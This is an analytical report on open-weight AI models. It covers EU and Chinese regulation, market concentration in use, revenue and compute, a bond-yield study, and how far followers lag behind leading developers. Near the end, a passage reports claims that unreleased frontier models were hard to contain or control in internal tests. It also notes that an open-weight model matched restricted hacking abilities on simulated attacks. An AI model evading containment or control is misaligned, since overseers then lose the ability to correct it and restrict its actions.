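Legal writers were still debating what stronger action could achieve. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) asked in November whether a government could enforce a ban on open weights. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that developers lose control of a model after publication, so export controls can work only at the right points in the supply chain. The hosts would be one such point for a model as large as K3.1 Pro, because few people have the hardware to run it themselves, but small models have no equivalent control point.

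The safety argument and the argument about China also call for different policies. Purchasing limits reduce American dependence on Chinese suppliers, but an attacker in another country can still download the weights. The November rule on data centres outside China comes closer to addressing the safety concern, because it makes the next model harder for Chinese developers to train. But it slows closed Chinese models as much as open ones.

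### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act normally requires developers of general-purpose models to adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of their training data and write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. Article 53 exempts open-weight developers from the documentation duties if their licence lets people freely use, change and distribute the model, but they still have to meet the other two requirements. A licence with revenue-based restrictions, like K3's, may not qualify.

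The exemption also ends for models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, secure them and report serious incidents. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 each used about half that much computing. K3.1 Pro has 104 billion active parameters, so by the usual rule of thumb it would exceed the threshold after training on about 16 trillion tokens. Qwen3 is estimated to have trained on more than twice that many, so K3.1 Pro has probably exceeded the threshold. Developers of the best open-weight models are therefore likely to have the same safety duties in Europe as developers of closed models, though the Act doesn't forbid them from publishing their models.

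### Beijing's draft export list

Beijing has more influence over the supply of open weights than Washington or Brussels, because Chinese developers publish most of the strongest models. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to large models and agents. The notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (MOFCOM, 2026), excludes technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before they transfer or license any listed technology abroad.

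In the interview *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (凤凰网, 2026), the commerce ministry's spokesperson promised automatic licences for open-sourcing AI technology, with approval more or less on filing. The spokesperson also said the draft export catalogue would ban exports of AI-driven technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of AI-assisted technology for finding software flaws. Both are close to the safety concerns about open weights. A strong general model may be able to do both, and the spokesperson didn't explain when such a model would count as a listed technology.

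The first decisions were permissive. Citing a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* that the two companies had already completed registration. The same account said the rules would ban exports of models trained on China's "core data" and restrict those trained on "important data". Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights less than two weeks later. The Straits Times opinion column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concludes that Beijing is letting models flow while making clear that it could stop them.

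If Beijing did tighten the rules, Chinese developers would have a reason to stop publishing weights but keep selling access. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft rules cover deploying restricted models abroad but exclude API access. Models already published, including K3.1 Pro, would remain available, so users wouldn't immediately have to fall back on Amazon's Ergo. But they would fall further behind the frontier until a developer elsewhere published something better.

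## Is AI capability spreading across developers or gathering in a few?

In 2026, AI use spread quickly, while two companies kept most of the revenue. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it is hard for anyone to restrict who uses them, but wide use doesn't mean that many developers can build the next model or earn much from it. Whether AI is spreading or concentrating depends on who can use a capability, who can build it, whose models people choose, who earns the revenue and who owns the hardware.

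Anyone with a little hardware can now run a fairly strong open-weight model. In September 2026, the best one that fits on a single server scored ten points below the top of the Intelligence Index, and the best one that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below, according to Mozilla. Users of closed models can lose access suddenly, as they did in June when export controls took Claude Fable 5 off the market for about three weeks, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026).

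Companies have shares of use, revenue and hardware, so for these three the Herfindahl index gives a standard measure of concentration. It is the sum of the squares of all the companies' market shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Four companies with equal shares give an index of 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. If one of the four has 70% and the others have 10% each, the index rises to 0.52. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same concentration, which is four in the first case and about two in the second.

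### Who can build a frontier model?

Capability isn't divided into market shares, so it is simpler to count how many developers are close to the frontier. The table uses Epoch AI's capability scores for 28 May 2026. A developer is within three months of the frontier if its best model scores at least as high as the world's best model did three months earlier.

| Distance from the frontier | Score needed | American developers | Chinese developers |
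| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three months | 156.63 | 2 (Google, OpenAI) | 0 |
| Six months | 153.45 | 4 (also Anthropic, Meta) | 0 |
| Twelve months | 147.27 | 5 (also xAI) | 3 (Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai) |

Small differences in score affect these counts. Anthropic missed the three-month mark by 0.45 points, far less than the uncertainty in its score, and xAI passed the twelve-month mark by 0.16 points. If DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind, as CAISI estimated, the last row would include a fourth Chinese developer.

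The number of developers close to the frontier had not risen over the previous year. On 28 May 2025, three developers (OpenAI, Google and Anthropic) were within three months of the frontier, and at least five were within six months, including DeepSeek and xAI. These figures use the same method and Epoch AI's scores for the leading models at the time.

Several developers then caught up at once. Until June 2026, only Anthropic and OpenAI had a model that scored 51 or more on the Intelligence Index. By 16 July six developers did, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). The newcomers were Moonshot, Z.ai, Meta and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. They had also moved closer to the leader, which the count alone doesn't show because more developers will pass any fixed score over time. Fable 5's lead over the next-best model shrank from four points to one.

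The list of six depends on the index as well as the date. It leaves out Google, which was second to OpenAI on Epoch's index in May. On the Progress Index in early December, Moonshot was just over three months behind and Amazon just under six months.

Perhaps nine or ten developers can build a model within a year of the frontier, and all of those counted here are American or Chinese. Some may have got this close partly by distilling the leaders' models. The leading group is much smaller. Artificial Analysis notes that one or two developers at a time have led its index for most of the period since late 2022.

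### Whose models do people use?

The most striking evidence that use is spreading comes from the router OpenRouter. In August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models there had open weights, and Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. Mozilla, which compiled the figures, also reports that DeepSeek passed Google in weekly requests on 3 August, after Google had led for 51 weeks.

OpenRouter's customers are not typical, however. People use a router to compare models or switch between them, which makes them unusually sensitive to price. A company that uses only Claude has little need for a router, and conversations in ChatGPT's own app never pass through OpenRouter. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* finds that developers on OpenRouter are increasingly replacing expensive frontier models with cheaper open ones for easier tasks.

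OpenRouter is also fairly small. Sacra puts its traffic at about 250 trillion tokens a month, or roughly 8 trillion a day. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, a single host, processes over 40 trillion a day, twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March. Fireworks mainly serves open-weight models, and no statistics cover companies that run such models on their own machines, so OpenRouter's data leave out a lot of open-weight use as well as closed use.

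Vercel runs a similar gateway for companies' finished applications and publishes spending as well as tokens. Its figures for July 2026 show how different the two can be:

| Developer | Share of tokens | Share of spending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 29.8% | 65.1% |
| DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai | 36% | 8.6% |
| All others | 34.2% | 26.3% |

Vercel publishes only some companies' shares, but they are enough to estimate the Herfindahl index within a narrow range. For tokens, the index is between 0.18 and 0.20, equivalent to a market split equally among five or six companies. For spending, it is between 0.44 and 0.49, equivalent to an equal split among just over two. Both estimates cover the same customers in the same month, yet the market looks competitive when measured by tokens and very concentrated when measured by spending.

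Token shares can also change fast. Google's fell from nearly 40% in April to 11% in July, while DeepSeek's rose from under 1% to a quarter. Most of July's change came from personal-assistant applications, so a few large customers may have caused much of it. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* rightly warns against treating one gateway as the whole market. Vercel also values every request at list price, which overstates spending by customers with discounts.

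### Who earns the revenue?

Anthropic's revenue was running at about $81 billion a year on 31 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). This run rate projects recent sales over a full year and comes from internal data that nobody outside the company has checked. Anthropic recorded $17 billion in revenue for July to September, or $68 billion at an annual rate.

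OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its projections. Before this pause, business sales had more than doubled between July and late September, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*.

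The two run rates aren't directly comparable. If a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the whole $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. On some such sales, OpenAI records only its own share. OpenAI's $50 billion would be about $70 billion by Anthropic's method (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). Anthropic's lead is therefore closer to 16% than to 62%.

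Other specialist developers earn very little by comparison. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts each of them below $1 billion a year, based on figures from late 2025 or 2026. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic. That would be over $10 billion, too much for six companies earning under $1 billion each, so either the six include large companies with other businesses or some of them have grown very quickly.

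If the market consists of OpenAI, Anthropic and those six, its Herfindahl index is about 0.42 to 0.44, depending on the accounting method. This leaves out Google and Microsoft, which makes the market look more concentrated than it is. You and Bye cite an estimate that the whole generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year in August. OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning $105 billion a year at that point, more than half of the total. If many small companies shared the rest, the index could be as low as 0.15.

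Some widely quoted market shares come from investors. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst's note on the company's planned stock-market listing, puts Anthropic's share of business spending on AI coding at 54%. This may repeat a matching December 2025 estimate by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. Vercel found that Anthropic received more than 80% of the spending on coding agents through Vercel's gateway. That figure at least comes from records of actual traffic, valued at list prices, though it covers one unusual group of customers.

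### Who owns the compute?

The leading developers are more evenly matched in computing power than in revenue. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much each of five American developers was using in December 2025, in the equivalent of Nvidia H100 chips:

| Developer | Estimated use | 90% interval | Share of the five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 28% |
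| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 19% |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 16% |
| SpaceX | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 10% |

The Herfindahl index for these five is 0.22, barely above the minimum of 0.20 for five companies. But the figure covers only developers that already have a great deal of hardware. China's Horinger data centre, by comparison, has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s.

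OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone holds about a quarter of the AI computing power sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* These shares put the Herfindahl index, a measure of concentration, at 0.12 or more for ownership, equivalent to at most nine equal owners.

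By that measure, ownership of computing capacity is less concentrated than revenue, but it is shifting towards the biggest owners, who also receive much of the developers' revenue. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September, or about 59% of its revenue. It has also committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, almost all for computing, and has to pay for some of that capacity even if it doesn't use it. Google competes with Anthropic as a developer but also benefits from its growth by renting it computing capacity.

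### Why the market could go either way

High fixed costs favour large companies. If a developer spends F a year on research and training and sells Q tokens that each cost c to serve, its average cost per token is

F / Q + c

A company with fixed costs of $10 billion that sells 10,000 trillion tokens has to recover $1 per million tokens on top of its serving costs, while one that sells a tenth as many has to recover $10. More sales also pay for more chips, which help the company build a better model and attract more sales. Large developers also see a wider variety of real work and can use what they learn from it in training.

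Imitation weakens this advantage because a follower's F may be a fraction of the leader's, and the hosts of an open-weight model pay none of it.

Customers also switch readily, at least on gateways, where changing models takes one line of code. On Vercel's gateway, 81% of July's tokens went to models that hadn't been available there six months earlier. Three-quarters of the teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July changed at least a tenth of their model mix.

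Vercel also offers a less convincing sign of low loyalty. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, its traffic recovered quickly, but nine in ten of the teams using it that month were new to it. Fable 5 had come out on 9 June and was unavailable for about three weeks, so it can only have been on sale for a few days before the suspension, and few teams had had time to become loyal.

PitchBook argues the opposite, estimating that a lead on benchmarks loses half its value in six to twelve months, while the cost of replacing a tool built into a company's software process lasts longer. Large companies may be locked in this way, although harnesses themselves are easy to replace.

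### When does a lead of a few months pay?

A short lead can earn most of the revenue if buyers value small improvements highly. Suppose a company has 100 tasks, each of which would take $120 of a person's time. On half of them, a cheap model always succeeds for $1 an attempt. On the other half, it succeeds 70% of the time, while the best model succeeds 80% of the time for $5. The extra ten percentage points save an average of $12 of human work per task, so the company pays the extra $4. The best model therefore receives 83% of the company's spending on models while handling half the tasks.

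Anthropic fits this pattern, with 30% of tokens and 65% of spending on Vercel. Its tokens cost 4.4 times the average for all other developers, and the premium grew in July as open-weight use rose. No single model has to stay ahead for long if the developer releases a better one before competitors catch up.

The lead also has to pay for itself. A developer breaks even on a model if

gross profit per month × months of lead ≥ cost of developing the model

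assuming that competition removes the profit afterwards. OpenAI probably failed this test with GPT-5. Epoch AI estimates that the model's gross profit over about four months didn't cover what OpenAI had spent on research and development in the four months before launch. The same four months would earn far more at 2026 levels of revenue, but development costs have risen too. Anthropic reportedly made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, though Mills points out that the figure left out staff's share-based pay and largely predated the company's biggest computing deals.

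A developer earns little from a lead when buyers can't use the extra ability or can get nearly all of it elsewhere. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored one point below Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index and cost $1.04 per task, while Fable cost $2.75. Kimi K3 scored three points below Fable and cost $0.94. If such small differences rarely change whether a task succeeds, most customers have reason to choose the cheaper models. Frontier models' share of use among Ramp's customers fell in August and September, which suggests that some did.

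Vercel's July figures don't show K3's full effect because it was on sale for only half the month. Even so, open-weight models' share of spending more than doubled, almost entirely because of K3 and GLM-5.2. These models cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's, so open-weight developers can also charge more for better models.

### What bond markets might reveal

If open models spread the gains from AI more widely than closed ones, investors might react differently to them. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, looked for such a difference in US government bonds across 47 model releases from late 2022 to August 2025, 23 of them open-weight. The study extends earlier research by Andrews and Farboodi, who found that long-term yields fell around the releases of leading models, nearly all of them closed.

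Economic theory links long-term interest rates to people's expectations. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer soon or expect a catastrophe, so investors demand higher yields before they will lend.

Björkegren tracked yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after it. Many of these periods overlap, so the study separates them with a regression of roughly this form:

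change in yield on day t = Σ αₛ + Σ βₛ + μ + ε

Here, s is the number of trading days from a release to day t. The first sum covers the closed releases near that day, and the second covers the open ones. μ is the general trend, and ε is everything the model doesn't explain. Summing the α values from day −15 to day 15 gives the total effect of a typical closed release, and summing the β values over the same days gives the total effect of a typical open one.

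The yield on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around releases of closed models and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around releases of open ones, though the rise was less certain than the fall. The effect was close to zero when Björkegren pooled all the releases. The gap between open and closed remained when the study left out pairs of releases, used shorter or longer periods, or compared the results with randomly chosen dates.

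The difference between the two effects, nearly 0.3 percentage points, is surprisingly large for events that included minor releases. The 47 periods of 31 days total 1,457 days, but the study spans only about 700 trading days, so a typical day falls within two periods. The regression splits each day's movement among overlapping releases by assuming that their effects add together.

A more serious problem is that yields didn't move more for better models, or for models closer to the frontier. If investors were reacting to AI, the most important releases should have had the largest effects. Other economic news near the release dates could explain the pattern, as Björkegren accepts. The study is fairly good evidence that yields moved differently around the two sets of dates, but weak evidence that investors expect open models to spread the gains, since they could equally have been expecting more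 investment, faster growth or greater danger.

### Models the public can't use

These comparisons cover only models that people outside the developer can use or test. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, published on 24 November 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones. The models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests, and staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

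Unreleased models make the gap between developers larger than the public lag suggests, but only if the leader holds its models back for longer than the follower does:

true lag = public lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

Suppose a follower releases a model that matches the leader's three months after the leader's release. If the leader had held its model for four months before release and the follower had held its own for one, the follower finished six months after the leader. Nobody outside the companies knows these delays. The Axios report doesn't establish how far ahead the internal models are, because it relies on employees' accounts rather than published tests.

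Anthropic has released its Mythos models only to selected organisations, which can use abilities that their competitors can't buy. So far this advantage has been temporary. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro about five months after Mythos 5 appeared, and AISI found that K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5 on simulated attacks. Anyone with enough hardware could then run a model with hacking abilities similar to those Anthropic had restricted.

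Public capability can therefore keep spreading while fewer developers hold the strongest capability. If leading developers stopped releasing their best models, open-weight developers would soon match the best public model. The measured lag would then fall towards zero even as the gap between open-weight models and the best unreleased ones grew.

### Could AI research turn a short lag into a lasting lead?

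A developer with better AI can use it to speed up research and so build still better AI. Spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers was doubling roughly every month in autumn 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Spending measures use rather than results, and it can't keep growing this fast for long, since a year at that rate would multiply it by about 4,000. Davidson estimates that AI labour has about doubled the speed of research, which suggests that results have grown much more slowly than use.

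Faster research doesn't by itself lengthen the lag. Suppose a developer's research speed depends only on how good its own AI is. A follower three months behind then passes through the same stages at the same speeds as the leader, always three months later. But those three months contain more and more progress. The table shows how much, in months of progress at today's speed:

| Months from now | Research speed doubles every year | Research speed doubles every three months |
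| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 3.9 | 8.7 |
| 12 | 5.5 | 34.6 |

In the faster case, the follower would still be only three months behind a year from now, but those three months would contain almost three years of progress at today's speed. A lead that large could be decisive in computer security or a military conflict.

The lag will grow only if followers progress more slowly than the leader did at the same stage, which a shortage of chips could cause. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, so a follower whose computing grows more slowly would gradually fall further behind.

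Many followers can also pay to use the leader's public models in their own research, an advantage that the simple calculation leaves out. A leader that sells its best model therefore helps its competitors catch up. Keeping the model internal would avoid this and strengthen a compounding lead, but the leader would lose sales. Anthropic has $70.7 billion of computing and other commitments due in the year to September 2027, and would struggle to pay for them if customers could buy nearly the same ability from someone else.
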